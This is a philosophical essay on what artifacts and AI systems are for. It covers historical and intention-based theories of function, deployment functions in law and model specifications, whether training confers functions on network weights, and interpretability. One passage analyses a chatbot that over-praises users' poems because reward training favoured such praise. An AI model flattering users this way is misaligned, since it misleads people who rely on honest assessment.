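Ruth Millikan's theory gives intention a role without making it the only source of function. She distinguishes *direct* proper functions, which things inherit from the earlier items they copy, from *derived* ones, which they get from whatever produced them. One of her examples is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has been before. The shade has no history of hiding anything, but the mechanism that changes the animal's colour has the direct function of matching its skin to its surroundings, and the new shade derives its function of camouflage from that mechanism.

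Millikan treats intentions like the chameleon's mechanism, holding that evolution has given them the function of producing whatever will accomplish the purpose they contain. So a can opener of a new design gets its function from its maker's intention, even if it can't open any cans. An ordinary can opener usually has its function both because people copied earlier can openers that worked and because its maker intended it to open cans. Sundback's jammed prototype has its function only because he intended it.

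The two sources can give a system different functions. For example, a company might copy the design of a popular chatbot to teach people French, when that design has spread through the industry because it keeps users talking. By Millikan's criteria, the new chatbot's functions could include both keeping users talking and teaching them French, and the theory gives a dissatisfied student no way to decide which should prevail.

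Preston keeps the direct functions and drops the derived ones. For other uses she borrows Cummins's causal roles, so a plate is properly for holding food but can also function as a saucer for a plant pot or as a weight that presses the water out of tofu. She doesn't deny that people have intentions, but she argues that intentions have a history too. People form the intention to put a plate under a potted plant only where they have both plates and potted plants. The drawback of her view is that a prototype that has never worked has no function at all, unless one brings the maker's intention back in just for this case.

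In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, Preston argues that attempts to adapt biological accounts of function to artifacts have made mistakes about selection and fitness. She thinks selection fails to pick out proper functions correctly even in biology. David Buller's weak theory helps explain why. It holds that a trait may persist because of what it does, even if it never outcompeted an alternative. The same could be true of a kitchen tool that never had a competitor.

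Fitness, however, has no cultural counterpart. An animal's fitness depends on surviving and leaving offspring, but people make forks, and how many they make depends on prices, fashion and table manners. Sales are a poor substitute for fitness because advertising can raise them without making a fork any better at picking up food. Preston concludes that we should study how people reproduce and use things. This is good advice for AI, where a company can copy a finished network exactly and will keep doing so as long as customers use it.

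### A plan for using it

Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, approach the problem as engineers would and start with a list of specifications. A theory of what artifacts are for should

- distinguish an artifact's few enduring, proper functions from its passing, accidental ones;
- allow an artifact to malfunction;
- require some support for the claim that an artifact has a function, even a broken artifact or one with a temporary use;
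- give intuitively correct functions to new inventions.

They admit that the choice of requirements is partly arbitrary, and invite anyone who disagrees to propose a better list and a theory to match. But the requirements do fit ordinary practice. Many warranties, for example, are void if the owner uses the product improperly, which makes sense only if some uses are proper.

Their own account is called the ICE theory, for intention, causal role and evolution. It starts with the designer's intention, a *use plan* that sets out how to use the artifact to reach some goal. The causal part requires the designer to have good reason, based on the artifact's physical capacities, to think that the plan will work. "Evolution" means that designers communicate the plan to users, who pass it on to other users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this last part is also mostly a matter of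 intention.

The theory handles the difficult cases fairly well. The jammed zipper has a function if Sundback had good reason to expect his plan to work. The matchstick spacecraft has none, because nobody could have good reason to expect it to work. For an AI system, the justification will have to come mainly from tests, since engineers often can't explain how a network arrives at its answers. De Ridder's version of the requirement allows for this, because he regards an explanation of how a thing works as very good evidence that it can do its job but accepts other evidence as well.

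Houkes and Vermaas also define "designer" broadly. Alexander Graham Bell developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, and later engineers adapted it for general communication. On their view, Bell and the engineers were all designing, and so is a parent who uses a telephone to listen to a sleeping child. They then need to explain why general communication is a proper function of telephones and child-minding only an accidental one. In *Of marigold beer* (2003), a reply to an earlier version of the theory, Preston argued that accounts based on intention without reproduction cannot satisfy the first requirement on the list. Her own approach readily explains the difference, because manufacturers have kept producing telephones mainly so that people can talk to each other.

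Artiga proposes combining the two ideas. In a paradigm case, an artifact is for doing F if people have reproduced things of its type partly because they did F, and if someone with control over it designs, produces or intends to use it for F. By this test, a new kind of AI product starts as a marginal case and can become a paradigm one if it works and people copy it for that reason.

### The vending machine in Panama

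In 1987, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a soft-drink machine built in the United States with a device for accepting quarters (25-cent coins), which he called a "two-bitser". When a quarter goes in, the device enters a physical state that Dennett labelled Q and accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal discs, called slugs, also put the device into state Q, so it makes mistakes.

Now someone takes the machine to Panama without changing anything inside it. American mints had struck Panama's quarter-balboas between 1966 and 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and vending machines couldn't distinguish the two. Suppose the machine accepts 1,000 coins in its first month there: 900 quarter-balboas, 60 US quarters and 40 slugs. As a detector of US quarters, it has been right 60 times and wrong 940 times. As a detector of quarter-balboas, it has been right 900 times and wrong 100 times,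 because US quarters now count as slugs in Dennett's story.

Dennett, following Millikan, thought the point at which the machine's job changed depended on how it got to Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise holder chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it was right the first time it accepted one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance was neither right nor wrong, and it acquired a function only when someone noticed that it was useful and put it to work.

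Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Searle could accept all of this, because they thought that a machine's states have meaning only through the people who use it. They held that human thoughts have their meaning regardless of how anyone interprets them. Dennett answered with another story, in which you want to see the year 2401 and have yourself put into hibernation inside a robot that must find energy and avoid danger for four centuries. The robot has to make its own plans, some of which may go against your interests. Dennett argued that if the robot's purposes are still only borrowed from yours, then ours are borrowed too, because natural selection built our bodies as survival machines for genes.

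Natural selection has no mind, so there are no intentions to consult about what a trait is for. Dennett concluded that when the evidence supports two accounts of a trait's function equally well, there is no deeper fact to decide between them. He thought the same was true of our thoughts, and that no function is fixed independently of interpretation. Even a designer's clear statement of purpose doesn't always settle what an object is for. Someone who tries to make a pocket watch may produce a terrible watch that is an excellent paperweight, and Dennett saw no reason why the maker's word should decide which it is.

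One can reply that organisms differ from tools. Fred Dretske thought that learning could give a creature's internal states functions that do not depend on anyone else's purposes. He allowed that an artifact might acquire such functions by learning, though it could not have them when first made. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the learning period and what follows, and Dennett agreed. The organisational account of function offers a different reply, that an animal's own needs set a standard for its heart independently of any user. An animal dies if its heart stops pumping, but a vending machine that accepts slugs instead of coins all day only costs its owner money.

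This second reply seems right to me, and it shows why the comparison between a heart and a coin detector fails. It is a weaker objection to Dennett's claim that functions can be indeterminate, because more than one description of what a part does may fit the animal's needs equally well. For artifacts, though, his own example leaves less to interpretation than his conclusion suggests, because whether the franchise holder chose the machine to detect quarter-balboas is a matter of historical fact. Dennett protested that the franchise holder might be a fool, but a fool would still have chosen the machine for a purpose.

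### What a credit scorer is for

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine an AI system called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550. Her bank considers this very poor and refuses her a mortgage. SmartCredit began as a general neural network, and its programmers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores human assessors had given. With different data, the same program might have ended up estimating people's political affiliation.

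Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose, if it has one: the intentions of its designers, whatever promotes the system's own survival (or the nearest equivalent), and the goal of the human and the AI system taken together. They would choose the one that gives the people interpreting the system the most knowledge, but they think it is far from obvious which one that is.

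Lucie's score of 550 is most naturally read as an estimate of her creditworthiness, and defining the system's purpose by its designers' intention gives that reading. On this definition, the system can also fail at its purpose while doing perfectly well on its training criterion. For example, if the old assessors habitually underrated people from Lucie's neighbourhood, a network that reproduces their scores will underrate her too.

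Survival is a much less promising source for a standard. SmartCredit survives if the bank keeps running it, and the bank might do so because the scores please its managers, which is a poor reason to call the scores correct. Unlike a cell, SmartCredit also does nothing to maintain itself, so it has no needs of its own that could provide a standard.

Considering the human and the AI system together lets us identify failures in how people use the system's output. Suppose SmartCredit's makers meant a score of 550 to prompt a closer look, but the bank's staff treat it as a refusal. The lending can then go wrong even if the score is accurate. But the bank wants safe loans and Lucie wants a house, so we can't state the goal of the combination until we have decided whose goals to include, which brings us back to people's intentions.

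### Developers, deployers and users

Suppose a developer trains a language model, and a travel company deploys it to answer questions about bookings. A customer asks it for help with her daughter's homework, and it adds two fractions incorrectly. Has it failed?

The developer's intentions are about the model, the travel company's are about the booking assistant, and the customer's are about one conversation. The wrong sum is not a failure of the booking assistant, though it may be a failure of the model if the developer offered the model as good at arithmetic. The customer's use of the assistant is like standing on a chair. She had a purpose and didn't achieve it, but she has no complaint against the travel company. She would have one if the assistant quoted her the wrong fare, even if the developer had never thought about fares.

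A reasonable rule, in the spirit of the use plan, is to judge a system by the intention of whoever offered it for that use. The offer matters more than private hopes because other people rely on it. This deployment function can change. De Ridder allows a new use to establish a function when it gradually becomes standard, so if thousands of families did their homework with the assistant and the company began to promote it for that, wrong sums would also count as failures of the assistant. Parts of the network can have deployment functions too, by contributing to what the whole system is for.

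The European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows a similar rule. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider specifies them in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. If the engineers think of a symptom checker as a toy but the company recommends it to clinics in its brochure, its intended purpose includes use in clinics. The Act also covers a change much like the move to Panama: a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk legally becomes its provider.

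It is harder to say what a general-purpose model is for. The Act defines such models by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but we can't tell from this ability alone which failures are faults. A general-purpose model may, like a sheet of steel, be for nothing in particular until someone adapts it, though this understates the purpose of a model whose developer advertises it for programming and writing. Another possible answer is that it is for following certain people's instructions within certain limits, and developers come close to saying this in their published documents.

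OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company intends its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, and then those of users. So if the travel company tells the assistant to discuss only bookings, refusing to help with homework is a success, whatever the customer wants. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also generally gives businesses more authority than users, but it gives users some protections that businesses cannot remove. For example, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. An assistant that pretended not to understand the homework question would fail by that standard.

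OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. This is unsurprising, because a statement of intended function should describe a standard that the product can miss. However, both documents are too general to settle many particular cases, such as how many wrong fares are too many for the travel company.

### Writing the statement down

A usable statement of intended function has to be specific enough for someone to tell whether the system is failing. It should also still apply when the system changes. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) observes that developers have to retrain AI systems, which changes their physical and logical make-up. He identifies a system partly by its "techno-function", such as predicting individual credit risk scores, and partly by the capabilities it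 must maintain in its context of use. A statement in these terms can apply to a retrained network, although someone still has to check that the new version meets it.

For SmartCredit, the bank might write:

> The bank provides SmartCredit to its loan officers to estimate how likely an adult applicant for a home mortgage is to miss three payments in the first two years. Officers must read the score together with the application and refer any score below 600 to a second officer. The bank expects 10 to 15 of every 100 borrowers who score between 500 and 600 to miss three payments. In a test on last year's loans, 12 in 100 did. Nobody may use the score for hiring or for choosing tenants. If a manager's instructions conflict with this statement, the statement prevails until the risk committee changes it.

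This statement names who offers the system, to whom, and for what purpose. It defines that purpose by an outcome in the world (missed payments) rather than by agreement with the old assessors. It also gives the conditions and manner of use, a measurable standard, some evidence that the system can meet that standard, the excluded uses, and who decides when instructions conflict.

If Lucie gets her mortgage after all and never misses a payment, that does not make her score of 550 a mistake, because the statement implies that at least 85 of every 100 borrowers in her range will not miss three payments. If 30 in 100 of those borrowers miss three payments, SmartCredit is failing, even if it still matches the human assessors perfectly. If a landlord gets hold of the scores and uses them to choose tenants who turn out to be bad, the statement gives him no grounds for complaint.

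The bank should also date the statement and keep the old versions, because after a failure it is easy to think of an intention that fits whatever happened.

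## Deciding whether training gives a network functions

The bank can say what SmartCredit is for because it offers the system to its loan officers for a purpose. But training set the values of SmartCredit's many weights, and nobody at the bank had a purpose in mind for any individual weight. If training is enough like natural selection, it could give those weights, or the behaviour they produce, functions that nobody intended. An engineer could then say that part of a network has failed to perform its function, even if nobody gave it that function.

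### What varies and what remains

Zebras whose stripes kept biting flies away left more foals, which inherited the stripes. *Function, persistence, and selection* (Bourrat, 2021) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's summary of this kind of process, in which members of a species vary, offspring resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

Gradient descent starts with a single network, usually with random weights, and uses the slope of the loss to adjust all the weights a little at each step. The network does not compete with other networks. The alternatives to a weight's current value are the values just above and below it. Gradient descent does not test these values before adjusting the weight, because the slope already indicates how they would affect the loss.

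| Process | What varies | What does the sorting | What remains | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Organisms with different inherited traits | Survival and reproduction | Traits whose bearers left more offspring | Parents pass traits to offspring |
| Gradient descent | Possible values of each weight | The slope of the loss | One new set of weights in place of the old | None during the run |
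| Reinforcement learning | Answers that the network actually gives | The reward | New probabilities for those answers | None during the run |
| Developers' choice of version | Whole trained networks | Tests | The version they release | Exact copies of its weights |

The lack of copying is a problem for the older historical theories. An item has one of Millikan's direct proper functions only if it is a reproduction of earlier items that did something useful. Even if we count each set of weights as the offspring of the set before it, since a small step leaves the two nearly the same, each generation has only one member, so no set ever leaves more offspring than a rival.

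After training, a company that releases a network copies its weights onto thousands of machines because the network did well in tests. The copies therefore fit Millikan's definition much better than the original does. But it would be odd if the network on the developers' own machine could not malfunction until someone copied it.

### Selection without copying

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement of copying. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction, or its differential retention (lasting longer than others), within a population. Garson's main example is the growing brain, which forms more connections between neurons than it keeps. Connections that are rarely active disappear, and activity in some can trigger the loss of others. The remaining connections were retained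 because of what they did, even though they do not reproduce.

Garson extends the selected effects theory to trial-and-error learning. An infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and comes to cry that way more often. The cry now has the function of attracting the father, although nothing has reproduced. He argues that people accepted the theory because it explains a trait's presence by its effects and allows for a trait to fail to perform its function. Explanations based on retention also do this, so he considers it arbitrary to require reproduction.

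Reinforcement learning in a language model is a lot like the infant's case. Training makes answers with higher rewards more probable, and the answers compete, because their probabilities must add up to 1. If the probability of "Warsaw" rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the probabilities of all the other answers together fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

The usual objection to Garson's theory concerns rocks on a beach. Waves wear away the soft ones first, so the rocks that remain are there because they are hard, but nobody thinks a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson first answered that these rocks are not a population, because the erosion of one makes no difference to the others. His critics then imagined rocks in a tumbler, where they grind each other down. The philosopher Peter Schulte made a similar point with a rockfall, and Garson now grants that Schulte's criticism calls for a substantive revision of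 the theory.

Restoring the copying requirement would not exclude all such cases. Garson cites Kenneth Schaffner's imaginary machine that clones ball bearings. Smooth bearings happen to fall more often into the gaps where the cloning takes place, so after a while most of the bearings are smooth, but their smoothness has no function.

Bourrat prefers to accept that the rocks' hardness has the function of resisting erosion, but he considers that function uninteresting. When things merely last, an improvement in one cannot spread to the others, so the process has practically no chance of producing anything as complex as an eye. He suggests that functions come in degrees, depending on how much selection has changed the things that have them.

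Gradient descent doesn't fit this contrast, because it makes no copies but can still produce very complicated structure. It can do this because each step builds on the improvements made by all earlier steps. The lack of copying is therefore a poor reason to class trained networks with rocks.

### An example with three weights

Take a single unit of a network, with three inputs and the output

y = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>x<sub>3</sub>.

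The unit's task is to reproduce x<sub>1</sub>. The inputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, while x<sub>3</sub> is always 0. All three weights start at 0.1. The loss is half the average squared difference between y and x<sub>1</sub>, and the learning rate is 0.5.

Because x<sub>3</sub> is always 0, the unit's error is (w<sub>1</sub> − 1)x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>. When we square this and take the average, the product of x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> drops out because they are independent, which leaves

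loss = ½[(w<sub>1</sub> − 1)² + w<sub>2</sub>²].

The slopes are therefore w<sub>1</sub> − 1 for the first weight, w<sub>2</sub> for the second and 0 for the third. In the first step w<sub>1</sub> goes to 0.1 − 0.5 × (−0.9) = 0.55, and w<sub>2</sub> goes to 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

| | w<sub>1</sub> | w<sub>2</sub> | w<sub>3</sub> | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| After one step | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.103 |
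| After two steps | 0.775 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.026 |

If training can produce selected effects at all, passing x<sub>1</sub> to the output is a selected effect of w<sub>1</sub>. The weight has grown because passing x<sub>1</sub> to the output lowers the loss.

Passing on x<sub>2</sub> only adds error, so training has shrunk w<sub>2</sub>. The remaining 0.025 is what is left of its starting value after two halvings, and it has no selected effect. But the unit as a whole has become nearly insensitive to x<sub>2</sub>, and since this insensitivity lowered the loss, we can count it as a selected disposition of the unit.

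The third weight is a by-product. Because x<sub>3</sub> is always 0 during training, w<sub>3</sub> makes no difference to the output, so its slope is 0 and training does not change it. It therefore persists without a selected effect. It is also four times as large as w<sub>2</sub>, so an engineer who saved memory by deleting every weight below 0.05 would remove w<sub>2</sub> and keep w<sub>3</sub>. If x<sub>3</sub> is ever 1 when people use the unit, w<sub>3</sub> will add 0.1 to the output, an effect that training neither favoured nor opposed.

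Useless weights last like this only when training doesn't penalize keeping them. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it reduced weights by 5 per cent each time, w<sub>3</sub> would fall to 0.095, then to about 0.09, and eventually to almost nothing, much as the cave fish's eyes did.

### Whether adjusting a weight is selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training does confer functions. They want to know whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and some theories of representation require such states to have functions. In their view, weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to last, as useful traits are in evolution, and a configuration's function is its role in reducing the loss. They see a crucial difference in that mutations are random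 while training moves weights towards a lower loss, but they think it is irrelevant to whether training confers functions. Both processes optimise something, which gives us a goal and normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

They seem right about randomness. Suppose a programmer trains the unit by trial and error. Her program tries w<sub>1</sub> at 0.55 and at −0.35, finds losses of about 0.11 and 0.92, and keeps 0.55. This is selection between variants, and it reaches the same value as the first step of gradient descent. In both cases w<sub>1</sub> is 0.55 because that value passes on more of x<sub>1</sub>. A historical theorist who insists that the two histories differ has to say why trying a value out matters when computing its effect does not. That difference doesn't change the explanation of why the weight has its value, or whether the weight can later fail.

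The absence of a population is a more serious difference, and Goldstein and Levinstein do not discuss it. Bourrat suggests measuring degrees of function with the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. In words, it is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change within members,

where the last average gives more weight to fitter members. Selection is the covariance term. Suppose three rocks have hardnesses of 2, 4 and 6, and the waves destroy the softest. The average rises from 4 to 5, and all of the rise is selection, since no rock has become any harder. Now treat the unit as a population of one. When w<sub>1</sub> goes from 0.1 to 0.55, the covariance is zero, because a single member has nothing to vary from. The whole change of 0.45 takes place within that member.

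By this measure, the hardness of the rocks has some function and w<sub>1</sub> has none. It is more plausible that the equation fails to measure what we want from a theory of function than that training confers no functions. A rock that survives the waves was just as hard before they came, whereas the weight became 0.55 because of what passing on x<sub>1</sub> does to the loss. The weight's effect therefore explains both why it survived and how it came to have that value.

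Goldstein and Levinstein's description of weights as lasting because they work is also not quite accurate, since training corrects failures as well as keeping successes. If w<sub>1</sub> had started at −0.1, it would have fed in x<sub>1</sub> with the wrong sign and made the error worse. The first step would have moved it to 0.45, and the weight would have had no earlier success to explain that value.

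The idea of lasting fits better late in training. Once w<sub>1</sub> reaches 1, its slope is zero and it stops changing. The slope of w<sub>3</sub> is also zero, so a weight can stay constant without doing anything useful. To tell the two cases apart, we can change both weights and continue training. If we lower w<sub>1</sub> to 0.5, it rises to 0.75 at the next step and 0.875 at the one after, but if we set w<sub>3</sub> to 0.9, it stays there. Training maintains w<sub>1</sub> because of its effect, which is close to what Godfrey-Smith required of natural selection when he tied functions to recent maintenance.

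Optimisation alone doesn't give a system a goal, or the ball in a bowl would have one too. Training differs because the loss scores the unit's output, so a weight has a slope only through its contribution to that output. Williams adopts an account of this kind from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who says three processes can stabilise a disposition: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the persistence of an organism or system. An outcome counts as a success if past outcomes of the same kind helped create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. This definition doesn't require a population, and gradient descent satisfies it.

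Someone who still holds that functions require copying can reach nearly the same result through Millikan's *derived* functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. According to Garson, Brandon Conley gives connections in the brain their functions this way, since the mechanism that prunes them evolved to produce connections like them. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, also defends derived functions as the way to deal with traits that first develop during an animal's life. For AI, the argument would be that programmers have copied gradient descent from project to project because it lowers losses. Lowering the loss is then the direct function of the training program, and w<sub>1</sub> derives its function from the program that set it. w<sub>3</sub> has no derived function because the program never adjusted it. But the weights of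 the first network trained in this way would have had no such function either, because nobody had yet copied the program.

The feedback account is better for AI because it relies on what training does to the particular network. Accepting it means giving up the claim that training is natural selection in Lewontin's sense. "Training selected this weight" is acceptable shorthand if the speaker can say which effect on the loss changed the weight or kept it in place.

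### When several processes act on one network

Williams holds that a network's training history sets its task, and he applies this view to an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They changed the internal activity of two language models that had only been pre-trained, so that it matched the real coordinates of cities less closely. The models then named the wrong country for a city more often. Williams objects that the experimenters should have measured how probable the answers were as text, rather than whether they were true, because training had not reinforced truth. A chatbot has usually also been through reinforcement learning and then a choice among versions, and its makers have to sell it.

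Reinforcement learning adds another standard but doesn't necessarily remove the old one, and the two can conflict. If the makers of the three-weight unit want it to reproduce x<sub>2</sub> after its first two training steps, one step on the new criterion lowers w<sub>1</sub> from 0.775 to 0.388 and raises w<sub>2</sub> from 0.025 to 0.513. If training stops there, the unit still passes on a good deal of x<sub>1</sub>, which was a success by the original criterion but is an error by the new one.

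Garson allows a trait to have conflicting functions. In one of his examples, the brain's reward system evolved to make us pursue things like food and sex, but through learning it can acquire the function of making us pursue cocaine instead. Fagerberg objected in 2022 that a theory should not produce conflicting standards. Garson finds the result interesting rather than embarrassing, and points out that the original selected effects theory also produces such conflicts. Among water striders, for example, selection between individuals can favour sexual aggression while selection between groups opposes it.

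This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether the unit is working. Requiring recent selection gives a clear answer for the unit. The present criterion is eroding w<sub>1</sub>, which would fall to about 0.01 after five more steps, so the remaining weight is a vestige. For a chatbot, the answer will vary from one disposition to another. Reinforcement learning may have reshaped how it answers medical questions without changing what it says about the capital of Somalia, in which case only pre-training accounts for the second. Developers also often penalise a model for drifting far from its pre-trained version. The penalty then actively maintains much of what pre-training produced, so those dispositions are not just left over.

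Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, separates what the loss favours within a single network from what competition favours between networks. The paper gives a theorem for the single network. Even with the best possible predictions, a network that treats two situations alike has extra loss if the next word differs between them in the training text, and none if the text never distinguishes them. Suppose the situations are equally common, and that after a certain phrase the next word is always "Warsaw" in one and always "Kraków" in the other. A network that treats them alike does best by giving each word a probability of 0.5. Its extra loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, each time the phrase comes up. If the phrase makes up one context in a thousand, the average extra loss is only about 0.0007.

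Dalla Riva predicts that a pressure towards simplicity will remove distinctions that offer so little gain before others, and that later training on another criterion can restore them. If it does, the later stage rather than pre-training explains why the network draws those distinctions. However, the theorem describes what the loss favours and does not guarantee that a real training run will produce it.

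Claims about competition between models must meet further conditions, which for Dalla Riva are explicit heredity, variation and selection. Developers' choice among versions of a model can meet them. Suppose developers train the three-weight unit three times, with w<sub>3</sub> starting at 0.1, −0.4 and 0.02. Training leaves all three values unchanged. The developers then test the units with x<sub>3</sub> at 1 and release the third because its output is closest to the target. Their choice explains why users get a unit with such a small w<sub>3</sub>, even though no training step changed that weight.

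Whether market selection among products explains anything inside a network depends on what each new product inherits from the last. A company that builds its new model from the previous model's weights can pass on particular dispositions, but one that starts again from random weights passes on only its methods and data. In the second case, good sales may explain why the company still rewards friendly answers, but not why any weight in the new model has its value.

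One can decide which of these processes count by asking, for each one, whether the feature would be different if the process had scored the feature's effects differently. Say a chatbot praises its users' poems too readily. If reviewers had marked such praise down, reinforcement learning would have made it rarer, so pleasing the reviewers is a selected effect of the praise. If the developers never compared versions for flattery, their choice of version added no selected effect, even though they released a chatbot that flatters. The praise is still not a success for a customer who was promised honest criticism, because that depends on the deployment function, which the company's offer sets regardless of training.

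### A network formed by chance

A program that draws three weights at random between −1 and 1, to three decimal places, will produce the trained unit's weights of 0.775, 0.025 and 0.1 about once in 8 billion tries. The resulting unit is a simple analogue of Swampman. It computes exactly what the trained unit computes, but its weights have no functions on any account that bases functions on training history.

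This is easier to accept for a network than for a person. The chance unit's w<sub>1</sub> passes on x<sub>1</sub> just as well as the trained unit's, and an engineer can analyse how both units work in the same way. The chance unit lacks only an explanation of w<sub>1</sub> by its effects, because w<sub>1</sub> is 0.775 by luck. It also gains a function once people start to use it. If they draw thousands of random units and keep the one with the lowest loss, they have selected it. If they train it further, training starts to maintain w<sub>1</sub>, and if they sell it for some purpose, it has a deployment function.

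In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana Kumar, Steve Petersen and John Wentworth look for an account on which the two units have the same functions from the start. Kumar thinks that evolution explains how hearts came to have a function, but he wants to know which facts about a heart amount to its having that function, even if the heart formed by chance in a swamp.

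Wentworth proposes an answer in terms of compression. Sometimes the shortest computer program that generates a description of a thing has the form

argmax<sub>x</sub> objective(x), subject to constraints(x),

which means "find the x that scores highest on this objective within these limits". If a program of this form is much shorter than any other kind, the thing is well modelled as the product of optimisation for that objective, whatever its actual history. His example is a network trained to play Go. To send someone its weights, one could describe the layers and the loss and then add a list of corrections. He admits that the weights would still look quite random after the description, but he expects what is left over to be true noise. He also suggests a looser kind of program for real products, since optimisation rarely goes all the way.

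Petersen tests the idea with an example in which someone spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood that happen to fit together into a nearly solid sphere. Wentworth says that the pile has the function of fitting together, though the same pieces did not when they were scattered around the world. He gives the same answer for a pile that washes up by chance, because it has the same features as a collector's pile. The advantage of the optimising program shrinks as the pieces drift apart, so functions come in degrees on this view too.

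But Petersen points out that rocks also compress well, if one knows the laws of physics and how the rock began. Physics can even supply the argmax, since physicists can state many of its laws as the optimisation of a quantity called action. Wentworth replies that the test is how much *further* an objective compresses a thing, given what one already knows. Petersen notes that this makes function depend on the observer's knowledge. Kumar likes the result, because the measure is objective once the starting point is fixed.

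For language models, the result depends heavily on that starting point. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 2 gigabytes, and the text that trained it may take up thousands of times as much. "Train this network on this text" is a short description only for someone who already has the text. A Go network's training is easier to describe briefly, because the network can learn from games against itself and the rules of Go are short. The three-weight unit is the least favourable case. Its weights take about 33 bits to write down, fewer than the word "minimise" takes in ordinary text, so no description of its training could be shorter. The proposal therefore gives w<sub>1</sub> no function, although we know exactly which effect on the loss produced its value.

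Petersen also doubts that compression provides a standard at all. A heart may be well modelled as the result of optimisation for pumping, but saying that it is *supposed* to pump is a further claim. Kumar replies that things that work for something we care about are supposed to keep working, but this brings in people's interests again. Treating every departure from the optimum as a defect would not separate harmful departures from harmless ones, because the list of corrections includes both. In the trained unit, w<sub>2</sub> at 0.025 adds a little to the loss and w<sub>3</sub> at 0.1 adds nothing, yet the list would have to show a larger correction for w<sub>3</sub>.

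Compression is more useful as evidence about how a network's weights arose. An engineer who finds an unlabelled file of weights can try different objectives, and if assuming one of them shortens the description of the weights by millions of bits, the weights almost certainly did not arise by chance.

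## Finding what a part inside a network is for

A camera's maker can say what the shutter is for because an engineer put it there to control how long light reaches the film. But neural networks are grown rather than built, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it, so researchers typically do not know how their own models perform a task. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), parts of a network often take on specialised roles that its designers did not anticipate.

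A network has no visible boundaries like those of a heart, so it is not obvious what counts as a part. Its diagram shows neurons, simple units that add up their inputs and pass on a result, but examining a single neuron seldom shows what it contributes to the whole. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that networks do not divide naturally along the lines of their architecture, and lists this among the difficulties of studying their insides. Researchers therefore often look for *features*, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons, and for *circuits*, which are groups of features or neurons that carry out a task together.

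### Functions that nobody intended

In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), the philosopher Hurshman argues that the parts of opaque networks do not get functions from their engineers' intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. A camera maker can intend a shutter to control exposure only if she believes that the camera will have a shutter and that the shutter will control exposure. An engineer who does not know that her network contains a part for recognising city names cannot intend that part to do anything.

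*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* accepts that engineers lack these beliefs but denies that they need them. On this account, a part has a deployment function if it contributes to what people design, deploy or use the whole system for. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. The minerals had the function of forming the plates because the plates helped the concrete do that.

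The two positions are more similar than they seem. Hurshman is right that nobody intended anything for the minerals in particular. But people who intend an end often rely on natural processes to achieve it, and can still complain when those processes fail. A baker who has never heard of yeast cells wants the dough to rise, and if it doesn't, it is natural to say that something has gone wrong with the yeast.

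The deployment account has to meet three requirements of its own. The first is a standard for when a part has failed. Suppose part of a translation system marks whether a noun is plural, and engineers damage it when they compress the weights, so that it no longer contributes to translation. Taken literally, the definition then gives the part no function, so it cannot be malfunctioning. Causal role functions have the same problem with a diseased heart. The account avoids this by saying that a part malfunctions when it does not make its "characteristic contribution". We can learn what is characteristic of a heart from millions of other hearts, but a part of a network may be the only one of its kind. A reasonable remedy is to compare it with the same part in the version that the company tested and released. The standard then depends on a little of the system's history, but not on how it was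 trained.

The second requirement, that a part can misrepresent something, is easier to meet when errors are occasional. If a part usually carries the information that a noun is plural but misses one noun, it still has that function because it contributes to other translations, so it has misrepresented this noun. If it has never carried that information in any version, it doesn't have the function, and missing a noun doesn't count as misrepresenting it.

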